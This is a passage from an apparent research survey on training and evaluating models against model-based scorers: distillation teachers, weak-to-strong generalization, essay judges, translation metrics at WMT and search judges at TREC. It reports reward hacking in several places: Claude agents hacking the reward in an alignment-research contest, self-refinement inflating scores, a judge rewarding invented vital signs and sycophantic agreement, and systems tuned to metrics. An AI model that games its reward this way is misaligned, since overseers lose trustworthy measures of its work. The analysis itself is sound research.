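Fresh responses don't help if the teacher scores them inaccurately. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution, and the solution's total score is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. Suppose the student gives a correct solution a log-probability of −40 and a wrong one −42, while the teacher gives them −60 and −50. The correct solution scores −20 and the wrong one −8, so training shifts probability towards the wrong one.

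Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, measured how often this happens. They sampled 16 solutions per prompt from each student and compared the scores of those with right final answers and those with wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a wrong solution scored higher.

| Student | Teacher | Mathematics (two sets) | CommonsenseQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
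|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 22.8, 27.0 | 39.2 | 27.8 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | 21.7, 26.4 | 38.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 36.3, 39.0 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-14B | 35.5, 38.6 | 33.6 | 47.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | 34.7, 37.9 | 31.9 | 50.4 | 65.6 |

Chance is 50%, so the scores were informative in mathematics but worse than chance for the Qwen models on SuperGPQA, a collection of specialised knowledge questions. Larger teachers helped by a few points at most, and the largest Qwen teacher gave the worst signal on SuperGPQA.

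Zhan and colleagues interpret these figures as the teacher's preference for wrong solutions. This is slightly too strong, because the score also depends on the student's probability. A wrong solution that the student rarely writes can score higher than a correct one even if the teacher assigns both the same probability. Length also affects the score, which sums differences over every token. Neither point improves the training signal, since the student learns from the score whatever its cause.

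One likely cause is that the teacher is scoring text unlike its own. Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead a student that has already made a mistake, because the teacher must continue from the mistaken step. They also point out a weakness in methods that score only the token the student chose. A low score makes that token less likely without identifying a better one, so an alternative that the student almost never samples gets little direct reinforcement.

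A teacher's benchmark results don't show whether it will be good at scoring a student's work. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned teachers with a reward for differing from a model similar to the student. These teachers kept their performance on the tasks, but the students distilled from them collapsed. When the reward favoured similarity instead, students did better than with standard distillation.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tiapkin and colleagues, whose students never drifted from the truth when they trained on their own responses. But their T5 teachers had trained directly on the simulated truth, and nobody marked any response right or wrong. Sampling new responses removes the errors that come from repeating a small dataset, but it doesn't stop a mistaken teacher from making the same mistakes on those responses.

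### Fidelity and accuracy

A student's distance from its teacher is hard to interpret even without reinforcement or repeated data. Stanton and colleagues define fidelity as how closely a student agrees with its teacher, and they found that their image classifiers could lose accuracy as fidelity rose. They also found that a student often fails to match its teacher even when it has the capacity to do so perfectly.

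Ramesh and colleagues found a similar result in language models. On two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and SVAMP, students that agreed more with the teacher tended to do worse.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), however, studied self-distillation on small datasets and found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the improvement from distillation, although no student matched its teacher completely. This is probably because a student with little data gains more by learning from its teacher than it loses by copying the teacher's errors. If so, fidelity is a reasonable guide to improvement early on but becomes less reliable as the student catches up with its teacher.

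### Students stronger than their teachers

The guide fails most clearly when the student is the more capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising models that know more than they do. They fine-tuned a small model on reference answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model directly on reference answers, to find out what it could achieve. The performance gap recovered is

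(student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller).

If the labeller is right on 60% of examples, the student is right on 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the labeller and the ceiling. Unlike the T5 experiments, these experiments simulated only the supervisor and took the ground truth from existing benchmark answers, chess solutions and people's preferences.

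Students from the GPT-4 family outperformed their labellers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. They recovered almost none of it on chess puzzles when the labellers were weakest, and only about 10% of it when predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer.

A student can be more accurate than its labeller only if it disagrees with some of the wrong labels, so its accuracy can rise while its agreement with the labeller falls.

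Burns and colleagues saw this pattern as they made the student larger. Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's errors, even though training rewarded copying. Changing the training objective to encourage the student to be confident in its own predictions reduced the copying further. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this change raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases the student then agreed with the truth more often than with the labels it had trained on.

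Students still learned some of their labellers' errors. When the student was much larger than its labeller, its accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy against the reference answers was highest recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Choosing the stopping point with a model-scored metric, accuracy against the weak labels, recovered 10 points less than choosing it with the reference answers.

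Later theory gives conditions under which disagreement is a gain. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that a student's error is at most the labeller's error minus the misfit, which is the student's remaining error on the weak labels. The reason is geometric. With squared error, a student that can represent any combination of its features settles on the point nearest to the weak labels. If the truth is also within its reach, the three points form a right-angled triangle, and

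labeller's error = misfit + student's error.

If the labeller's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is 3. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removed a restrictive assumption about the shape of the set of possible students.

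A developer can measure the misfit without any reference answers, but it can be a poor estimate of the gain. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two possible truths that are consistent with the same weak labels and the same trained student, so the misfit is 1 in both cases. Under one truth, the labeller's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training has made things worse. Under the other, the labeller's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training has helped. Part of the truth lies outside what this student can represent, and a developer can't tell from unlabelled data whether the student has discarded that part or an error.

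A small number of correct labels can be enough to choose among several labellers. Li and Cai prove that the number needed depends on how many labellers are compared and how their students differ, not on the size of the student's representation. Their proofs cover only students whose predictions are linear in the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

Other work examines what stops a student from copying everything. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a linear student with exactly the teacher's capacity and training method. If the student sees only *m* labelled inputs, training can change it in only *m* directions, so it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a small neural network that corrects wrong labels early in training when data are abundant, but can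 get worse with too much training. This resembles the decline that Burns and colleagues saw within a single pass.

Several newer methods try to avoid harmful labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question, and uses weak labels selectively. With GPT-2 as the labeller, this recovered 14.9% of the gap on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. The confidence method recovered −10.8%, meaning its student was less accurate than the labeller. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak teacher's internal representations to predict which of its labels to trust.

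The largest reported gain came from automated research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a contest to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on labels from one with half a billion. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap after seven days of work on existing methods. Claude agents recovered 97% after another five days. But the agents were optimising this percentage, and Anthropic reports that they also hacked the reward in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production.

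### Labelling outputs before training against a judge

If a few correct labels can repair a model-scored metric, it matters which outputs people label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who corrects a model judge with a small set of labels and then trains against it. Labeling typical outputs of the current model, the natural choice, can miss a rare kind of output that the judge overrates, which training then makes common.

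The paper's method, envelope sampling, draws outputs from a model already optimised against the uncorrected judge, which often overrates them, and gives extra weight to the less likely outputs. The developer labels the sampled outputs, uses the labels to correct the judge, and trains the original model again against the corrected judge.

In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented ones. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. When those eight were typical outputs, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after 128 updates, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they were envelope samples, the share was 1.0% and quality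 was 0.658. The judge's original completeness score rose in both cases, so it would not have revealed the difference. The labels and quality scores came from another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than a physician, so any error it shared with the judge would have gone unnoticed.

The second experiment used trivia questions with known answers. A user endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions, and optimising it against the judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on typical outputs, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all of those labels went to correct answers. After 256 envelope labels, the error rate was 2.1%. Dandapanthula and colleagues needed about 450 envelope samples to label both possible answers to all 58 questions, compared with more than 14,000 typical samples. This ratio of about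 31 to 1 is close to what their theory predicts when roughly one typical output in 32 is wrong.

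## Human ratings of essays and translations tuned to a model's score

Essay and translation tasks have no single correct answer, so people have to rate the outputs to measure the gap between a model's scores and human judgment. Few of these studies follow a whole training run. Most examine optimisation that takes less compute and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, where either a model revises its own draft or researchers use a metric to pick the best of many drafts.

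### One model as author and judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied essay editing with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded. They started with 23 human-written college application essays and used the same model as author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

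The researchers also hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them rated each essay on the same rubric, and no annotator saw two drafts from the same editing sequence. The annotators and the model used the same scale, so the gap is the difference between their scores.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores were close to human scores for the original essays but much higher for the edited ones. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's levelled off.

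Pan and colleagues tested whether a model judge likes machine-written prose more than people do, which could explain why its scores differed from theirs. They added a second judge, also GPT-3.5 with the same rubric, that saw one essay at a time without the earlier drafts and feedback. Its scores had no influence on the editing. They stayed close to the human ones, so a general preference for machine-written prose doesn't seem to explain the difference.

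The researchers then varied whether each role saw one earlier round or three. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap wasn't statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same ways. A simpler explanation is that the judge gives credit for following its own advice when it can see that advice, but then the gap should have persisted when the judge saw three rounds and the author one. Each setting had only 23 editing sequences, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another doesn't prove that the settings differ.

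GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its scores were still too high, especially in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose towards the end instead of falling. This may mean stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

A developer can easily replicate the control by having the judge score each final draft in a fresh context. This should catch score inflation caused by the conversation, but not flaws that the judge misses in any context.

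### Training on a rubric

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the total points for the criteria met. Suppose a clinical note earns one point for each of ten items, but the doctor and patient discussed only seven. A truthful note earns 7 points, while one that invents the other three items earns 10. Dandapanthula and colleagues saw this failure in their experiment with invented vital signs, though a model, not a physician, supplied the reference judgements.

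The essay ratings suggest which criteria are risky. With GPT-3.5, the human and model scores kept rising together only on conventions. On depth, details and style, the human ratings levelled off after the first round or fell in the last few rounds. Grammar has rules that both people and models know well, but a judge scoring depth can easily reward the wrong thing. An overall score mixes the two kinds of criteria, so a developer learns more if people rate each criterion separately.

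### How a metric picks a translation

Human ratings are much more plentiful for translations, largely because of the yearly evaluation campaigns of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Researchers have used these ratings to train models, called quality metrics, that predict how a person would rate a translation. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX compare the translation with a human-written reference. Reference-free metrics such as COMET-QE need only the source text and the translation. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

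A translation system can use a metric to choose among candidate translations. In reranking, which is best-of-*n* sampling for translation, the system picks whichever of many candidates scores highest on a reference-free metric. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, it scores each candidate on a reference-based metric, using the other candidates as references, and picks the one with the highest average. Suppose the metric gives candidates A and B a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.7. The averages are 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, so the system picks B.

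MBR decoding is a graded form of majority voting and has the same weakness. If many candidates contain the same mistake, a translation with that mistake will resemble more of the others and score higher. MBR decoding is also slow, because 128 candidates require about 16,000 comparisons per passage.

To avoid scoring many candidates for every translation, developers can store the metric's picks and train a student model on them as if people had written them. The student learns to write similar translations in a single attempt, without running the metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) note in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that this is more practical when speed matters. But the picks are pseudo-labels, so the student can learn the metric's mistakes along with its good choices, and switching the metric off afterwards doesn't undo this.

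### Human ratings of the picks

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary decoding, which searches for the most probable translation, with four other ways of picking one. The study used two large translation models and two small ones, with up to 200 candidates per sentence. Annotators rated the results from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). Each cell below gives the COMET score followed by the human rating.

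| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.580 / 4.28 | 0.536 / 3.62 | 0.303 / 3.68 | 0.481 / 3.92 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 0.601 / 4.19 | 0.621 / 3.25 | 0.407 / 3.67 | 0.555 / 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.628 / 4.33 | 0.644 / 3.65 | 0.472 / 3.90 | 0.639 / 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 0.636 / 4.27 | 0.624 / 3.66 | 0.448 / 3.79 | 0.613 / 4.05 |
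| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 0.642 / 4.30 | 0.674 / 3.72 | 0.501 / 3.83 | 0.661 / 4.09 |

COMET and the human rating use different scales, so subtracting one score from the other would be meaningless, but we can compare whether each rose or fell. COMET rose in all 16 comparisons with ordinary decoding. The human rating fell in all four comparisons that used COMET-QE alone, though the drop was negligible on the small German model. It rose in 11 of the other 12. Seven of those increases were statistically significant, six of them on the small models.

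The size of a COMET gain predicted human ratings poorly. On English–Russian, COMET-QE reranking and MBR decoding had almost the same COMET score, 0.621 and 0.624, but people rated them 3.25 and 3.66.

Tuned reranking combines four reference-free metrics with the translation model's own probability. Fernandes and colleagues set the weights by maximising COMET on separate sentences that had human references. Tuned reranking did better than COMET-QE alone, possibly because a flaw in one metric has less influence on a combined score, or because tuning against human references penalises combinations that favour bad translations. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

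A second learned metric would not have exposed the failure. On English–Russian, COMET-QE reranking also raised the BLEURT score from 0.695 to 0.713. BLEU fell from 23.9 to 20.3. But people rated tuned reranking slightly above ordinary decoding, even though it also lowered BLEU, to 22.4.

In a second evaluation, experts marked individual errors in the large models' translations. On English–Russian, they found 49 critical errors with ordinary decoding, 80 with COMET-QE reranking and 45 with tuned reranking. Major errors numbered 239, 254 and 141. Both forms of reranking raised COMET scores, but COMET-QE reranking added errors while tuned reranking removed many.

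Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag repeated the comparison with a language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and 128 candidates per passage. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, had an average MetricX error score of 1.58 over 14 language pairs. Choosing candidates by MetricX cut it to 0.66. The score from XCOMET-XXL, a learned metric from another family, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

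The researchers then had people mark errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen with a single metric were generally no better than greedy decoding, and in four cases they were significantly worse. Ensembles worked better. In an ensemble, each metric ranks the 128 candidates and the program keeps the one with the best average rank. The best ensemble was significantly better than greedy decoding across the six pairs. The table gives the average human error score for two of the pairs, and lower scores are better.

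| Text | Greedy | Picked by MetricX | Picked by XCOMET-XXL | Picked by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.52 | 2.16 |
| English–German user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 5.43 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.06 |
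| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.28 | 1.58 |

Most of the individual differences are within the noise, and only one person rated each translation. Still, the ensemble beat greedy decoding on five of the seven kinds of text, while MetricX did so on three and XCOMET-XXL on one.

Picking translations by a single metric often seems to have made them more fluent but less accurate. On the Chinese reviews, picking by MetricX lowered the score for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the one for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one passage, a seller says that an order hasn't gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both picked a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The human rater gave this translation a severe accuracy penalty of 10 points, while MetricX rated it well above the greedy translation, which had no accuracy errors.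 Two other metrics scored the wrong translation below the greedy one, so an ensemble of metrics can avoid such a pick.

Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations picked using a single metric to those from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency, and that because newer models are already fluent, picking this way now mainly does harm. The 2022 ratings fit this explanation fairly well, since the small models improved clearly and the large English–German model hardly at all. If the explanation is right, the same tuning becomes less useful as the underlying model improves, and the metric's scores barely show this.

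### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The 2025 campaign tested this on systems that many teams had built independently. Before the human ratings were ready, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warning that automatic scores might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding. Some teams had also trained their models to optimise the same metrics, and some had used one of the ranking's judge prompts directly as a reward.

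The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combines five scores for most language pairs. Two come from GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A acting as judges, and three come from learned metrics. AutoRank puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and rescales the average so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a number equal to the total number of systems. Averaging was meant to limit the influence of any one metric. The preliminary report acknowledges that averaging has limits, because the learned metrics correlate strongly with one another and teams may have tuned their systems to the judges too.

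*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) presents the official ranking, which is based on human ratings. For most language pairs, annotators marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. The clearest reversal was for Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model that AutoRank put first in every language pair but one. People ranked it considerably lower. Its best human result was a rank of 1–3 on English–Korean, a statistical tie for the top three places. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human ranking, winning in 14 pairs.

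*Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a distilled student model that trained on candidate translations from several large language models, using them as pseudo-references. The student then went through reinforcement learning with rewards designed to match both human preferences and evaluation metrics. The human ranking suggests that it matched the metrics better than the human preferences.

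AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri, where it came 21st. The organisers didn't trust the learned metrics for that pair and used only chrF++, which measures overlap with a human reference. The result fits the idea that the model's lead depended on the learned metrics, but the model may just be weak in Bhojpuri, for which little training text exists.

For some systems, the two reports together give both ranks on the same language pair.

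| System | Language pair | Place by AutoRank among systems that people rated | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | English–Egyptian Arabic | 15th of 18 | 3 |
| IRB-MT | English–Egyptian Arabic | 17th of 18 | 7 |
| Command R7B | English–Egyptian Arabic | 18th of 18 | 11–14 |
| CommandA-WMT | English–Czech | 3rd of 19 | 5–6 |
| CUNI-MH-v2 | English–Czech | 19th of 19 | 16 |

This table gives each system's best human rank in any pair, so it overstates how far systems usually climbed. CommandA-WMT dropped even in its best pair.

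That system also gives the campaign its closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it is Command A with further preference training and MBR decoding. On English–Egyptian Arabic, AutoRank gave the tuned version 4.0 and the original 8.3, where lower is better. Human raters ranked the original third. They never ranked the tuned version higher than 5–6 in any language pair, so they must have placed it below the original here.

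The five component scores show where AutoRank went wrong in this case. GPT-4.1, as judge, gave the original Command A 80.0, ahead of the tuned systems CommandA-WMT (75.4) and Shy-hunyuan-MT (75.0). All three learned metrics put both tuned systems ahead of the original, and the other judge, Command A itself, also scored them slightly higher. Both judges were contestants themselves, so AutoRank is partly circular, though Command A did not favour its own translations here.

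Metric-tuned systems were often strong for their size, though not as strong as AutoRank indicated. Among open systems with at most 20 billion parameters, Shy-hunyuan-MT was in the winning group in 10 language pairs. Human raters ranked Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that uses both MBR decoding and a reference-free metric to choose its translations, first outright on English–Chinese. Algharb builds on Qwen 3, whose 235-billion-parameter version ranked only 6–11 on the same pair. Algharb also had extra training on translation, so the metrics don't account for all of its success, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

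AutoRank's errors also affected which systems people rated. The organisers could afford human ratings for about 18 systems per pair, so they reserved eight places for the best small open systems by AutoRank and gave the others to the best of the remaining systems. IRB-MT, a small open system, was only 22nd overall by AutoRank on English–Egyptian Arabic, but people ranked it seventh. Gemma-3-27B, which was too large for a reserved place, had a slightly better AutoRank score and got no human ratings. Nobody can tell whether the metrics underrated systems like this without human ratings, and their automatic rank stands as the official result.

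### Newer judges and the 2026 campaign

For 2026, the organisers changed the rules so that people would rate every system except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). They also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking, so teams could no longer advertise a first place that they might lose after the human ratings.

However, human references have become less independent. For its 2026 test of automatic metrics, WMT provides reference translations that are machine translations corrected by people, or selected and reviewed by a program. A metric that compares systems' output with these references may favour the systems that produced the original translations. WMT still judges the metrics against people's ratings of the systems.

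*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) illustrates why human ratings matter. Its automatic scorer gave corrected machine translations the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Correcting a good draft may produce better translations, but a scorer biased toward machine-like text would give the same ranking, and the paper leaves the question to the official human evaluation. Removing one step of the scoring method changed about 10% of the individual scores without swapping any two systems, but this stability doesn't rule out bias in the scorer.

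Some developers have already stopped using the older learned metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on its translation model, states that XCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead. Switching makes sense if the newer judge agrees better with people, and Cohere's internal tests suggested that strong models do. The switch helps only until developers start training against the new judge, as some WMT25 teams did with an earlier one.

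Model judges can also be unreliable in particular languages. In the WMT25 ratings, people scored the human translation into Icelandic 20 points above the best machine system. Command A scored that human translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that Command A, which Cohere hadn't optimised for Icelandic, systematically underrates it.

Readers have no way to check many published results for such problems. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

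## Search evaluations in which one model both ranks and judges

As in the translation campaigns, many teams enter systems in public search evaluations, and both people and models judge the results. Circular evaluation is also unusually easy to study in search, because a search system and a model judge both predict which passages are relevant to a query. A developer can therefore use the judge as part of the system with very little work.

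### How a search evaluation works

The best-known evaluations take place at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. The organisers publish a set of queries, and each system returns a ranked list of passages, often 100, for each query. A system's full set of lists is called a run. A collection can hold more than 100 million passages, too many to label, so the organisers pool the top passages from all the runs, for example the top 20 from each list. Assessors label each pooled passage, typically from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and these labels are the answer key for all the runs.

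The usual score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is higher when the best passages come first. In its simplest form, it divides the label of the passage at rank *i* by log₂(*i* + 1) and adds up the results. It then divides that total by the highest total possible for any ordering of the labelled passages. Suppose the pool has three passages, and a system ranks them so that their labels are 1, 3 and 1. The total is 1 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 3.39. The best order, 3, 1, 1, would give 4.13, so the NDCG is 0.82. NDCG@20 counts only the first 20 ranks.

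To compare a model's labels with people's, researchers score every run with both and see how far the two leaderboards agree. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that the leaderboards put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If they disagree on a fraction *d* of the pairs, and there are no ties,

τ = 1 − 2*d*.

Identical leaderboards have a tau of 1, and a tau of 0.9 means that they disagree on 5% of pairs.

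### The case for model-made labels

The judge at the centre of the dispute is UMBRELA, which Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released as an open-source reproduction of a method Microsoft had described for its Bing search engine. It gives a language model a query and a passage and prompts it for a grade from 0 to 3. The tests below used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model.

TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes answers from retrieved passages, compared UMBRELA with NIST's assessors. The organisers took fresh queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, to reduce the risk that a model had already seen relevance labels for them. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) analysed 77 retrieval runs from 19 teams. On the 27 queries that people labelled without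 a model's help, tau between the run rankings produced by UMBRELA's labels and by human labels was 0.89 for NDCG@20 and 0.94 for NDCG@100. They concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace human ones for comparing whole runs.

They also tried two cheaper forms of human labelling. In one, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0 before people labelled the rest. In the other, it removed the same kind of passages, but people could also see and change its grades for the rest. Neither form raised the agreement noticeably, though each covered a different set of queries, so small benefits would have been hard to detect.

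Agreement was much weaker on single queries, where tau averaged 0.55. Many of the differences evidently cancel out when scores are averaged over 27 queries. UMBRELA was also more lenient than people were, marking 108 of about 332 pooled passages per query as not relevant, compared with their 172. Such leniency can raise every system's score without changing the ranking.

### Agreement among the best systems

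Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that a few weak systems can inflate tau. Almost any labels will separate a poor system from an excellent one, but researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. When Clarke and Dietz kept only the top 20 systems by human labels, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.51, so the two sets of labels ordered about a quarter of the system pairs differently. The system ranked first by UMBRELA's labels ranked fifth by human labels.

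One run, which Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo built to do well under automatic evaluation, showed how a team could exploit the judge. The team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. The run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. The team hadn't used UMBRELA's prompt, so using the same underlying model seems to have been enough to get the higher rank.

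The figure of 0.51 reflects more than UMBRELA's errors. Systems near the top have similar scores, so two panels of people might also rank them differently. Nobody knows how often, because the assessors did not label any of these queries twice.

### Re-ranking every system with the judge

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using the judge as the last stage of its system. They sorted each list in each run by UMBRELA's grades, keeping tied passages in their original order. They scored the re-ranked runs with human labels and again with UMBRELA's. The table compares the resulting leaderboards, with the top systems again chosen by human labels.

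| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs | Pairs in disagreement after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 18% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 28% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26% |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 | 31% |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 | 70% |

Twelve of the re-ranked systems had an NDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, which would leave almost no room for improvement. By human labels, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72, at least 0.23 lower.

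Yet re-ranking consistently improved the runs by human labels too, so a team that wanted better search results would have been right to add the judge. It failed only as a measure of the systems that contained it. Similarly, in a separate run, the Waterloo team re-ranked the track's baseline with a language model, which moved it from ninth to fourth place by human labels and from seventh to third by UMBRELA's.

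The definition of NDCG explains much of the failure. A list sorted by the judge's grades can lose points under those grades only by missing a passage that the judge rates highly, so differences in how well systems order their passages mostly disappear from the score. In the earlier example, people labelled the three passages 1, 3 and 1. If the judge labels them 3, 3 and 1, the list scores 1.0 under the judge's labels whichever of the first two passages comes first. Under the human labels, it scores 0.82 in the original order and 1.0 with those two swapped.

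The top-five result is the most striking and the least certain. Five systems make only ten pairs, and a tau of −0.40 means the leaderboards ordered seven of them differently. There is no figure for the original top five to compare it with. Among the top 20, re-ranking raised disagreement by only about four percentage points. The change among the top 60 is better supported, because disagreement rose from 8% to 18% across 1,770 pairs.

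All these results depend on the same 27 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues recomputed their overall tau on random subsets of those queries. It averaged 0.81 with 18 queries and 0.77 with nine, so even the comparison of all 77 runs was sensitive to the number of queries.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, repeated the simulation on the same data and got the same figures, which checks the calculation but isn't independent evidence. One of them, Nick Craswell of Microsoft, had also co-written the study that recommended UMBRELA's labels. They advise against using a judge if a system under test may include the same procedure or a closely related one. For evaluations with several judges, they suggest a majority vote that leaves out any model related to the system.

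### Overrated passages

Re-ranking also brings the judge's mistakes to the top of the list, which is an instance of regressional Goodhart. A passage that the judge wrongly grades 3 moves above passages that it correctly grades 2.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters grade passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, two earlier search evaluations with human labels. The models' grades were too high in 45% to 67% of cases and too low in only 5% to 12%. Most of the errors were moderate, such as grading an irrelevant passage as somewhat relevant. These models are much smaller than GPT-4o, so the rates probably overstate the problem for UMBRELA, but UMBRELA also graded leniently in 2024.

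A developer can't remove the overrated passages by discarding grades that the model is unsure of. On the 2019 data, Gemma, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, had an average confidence of 0.989 when it wrongly marked a passage as relevant and 0.987 when it did so correctly. Comparing passages in pairs gave a more useful signal. Yu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the model's preference changed with the order in 24% to 45% of cases. When the preference stayed the same, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

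### Judges and related rankers

In the simulation, the ranker and the judge used identical grades. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, asked whether a judge also favours rankers that merely resemble it. For the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning queries, they had seven rankers based on language models re-order the top 100 results from BM25, a standard keyword method. For comparison, they built "oracle" rankings by sorting the results by their human labels, and made worse versions by swapping good passages with bad ones. The table gives NDCG@10 for some of the 2019 rankings.

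| Ranking | By human labels | By Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 (a fine-tuned ranker) | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| The same, with the third passage and the third from last swapped | 0.824 | 0.827 |

The sorted list scores higher than all seven model-based rankers under human labels, but lower than all of them under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards model-based rankers.

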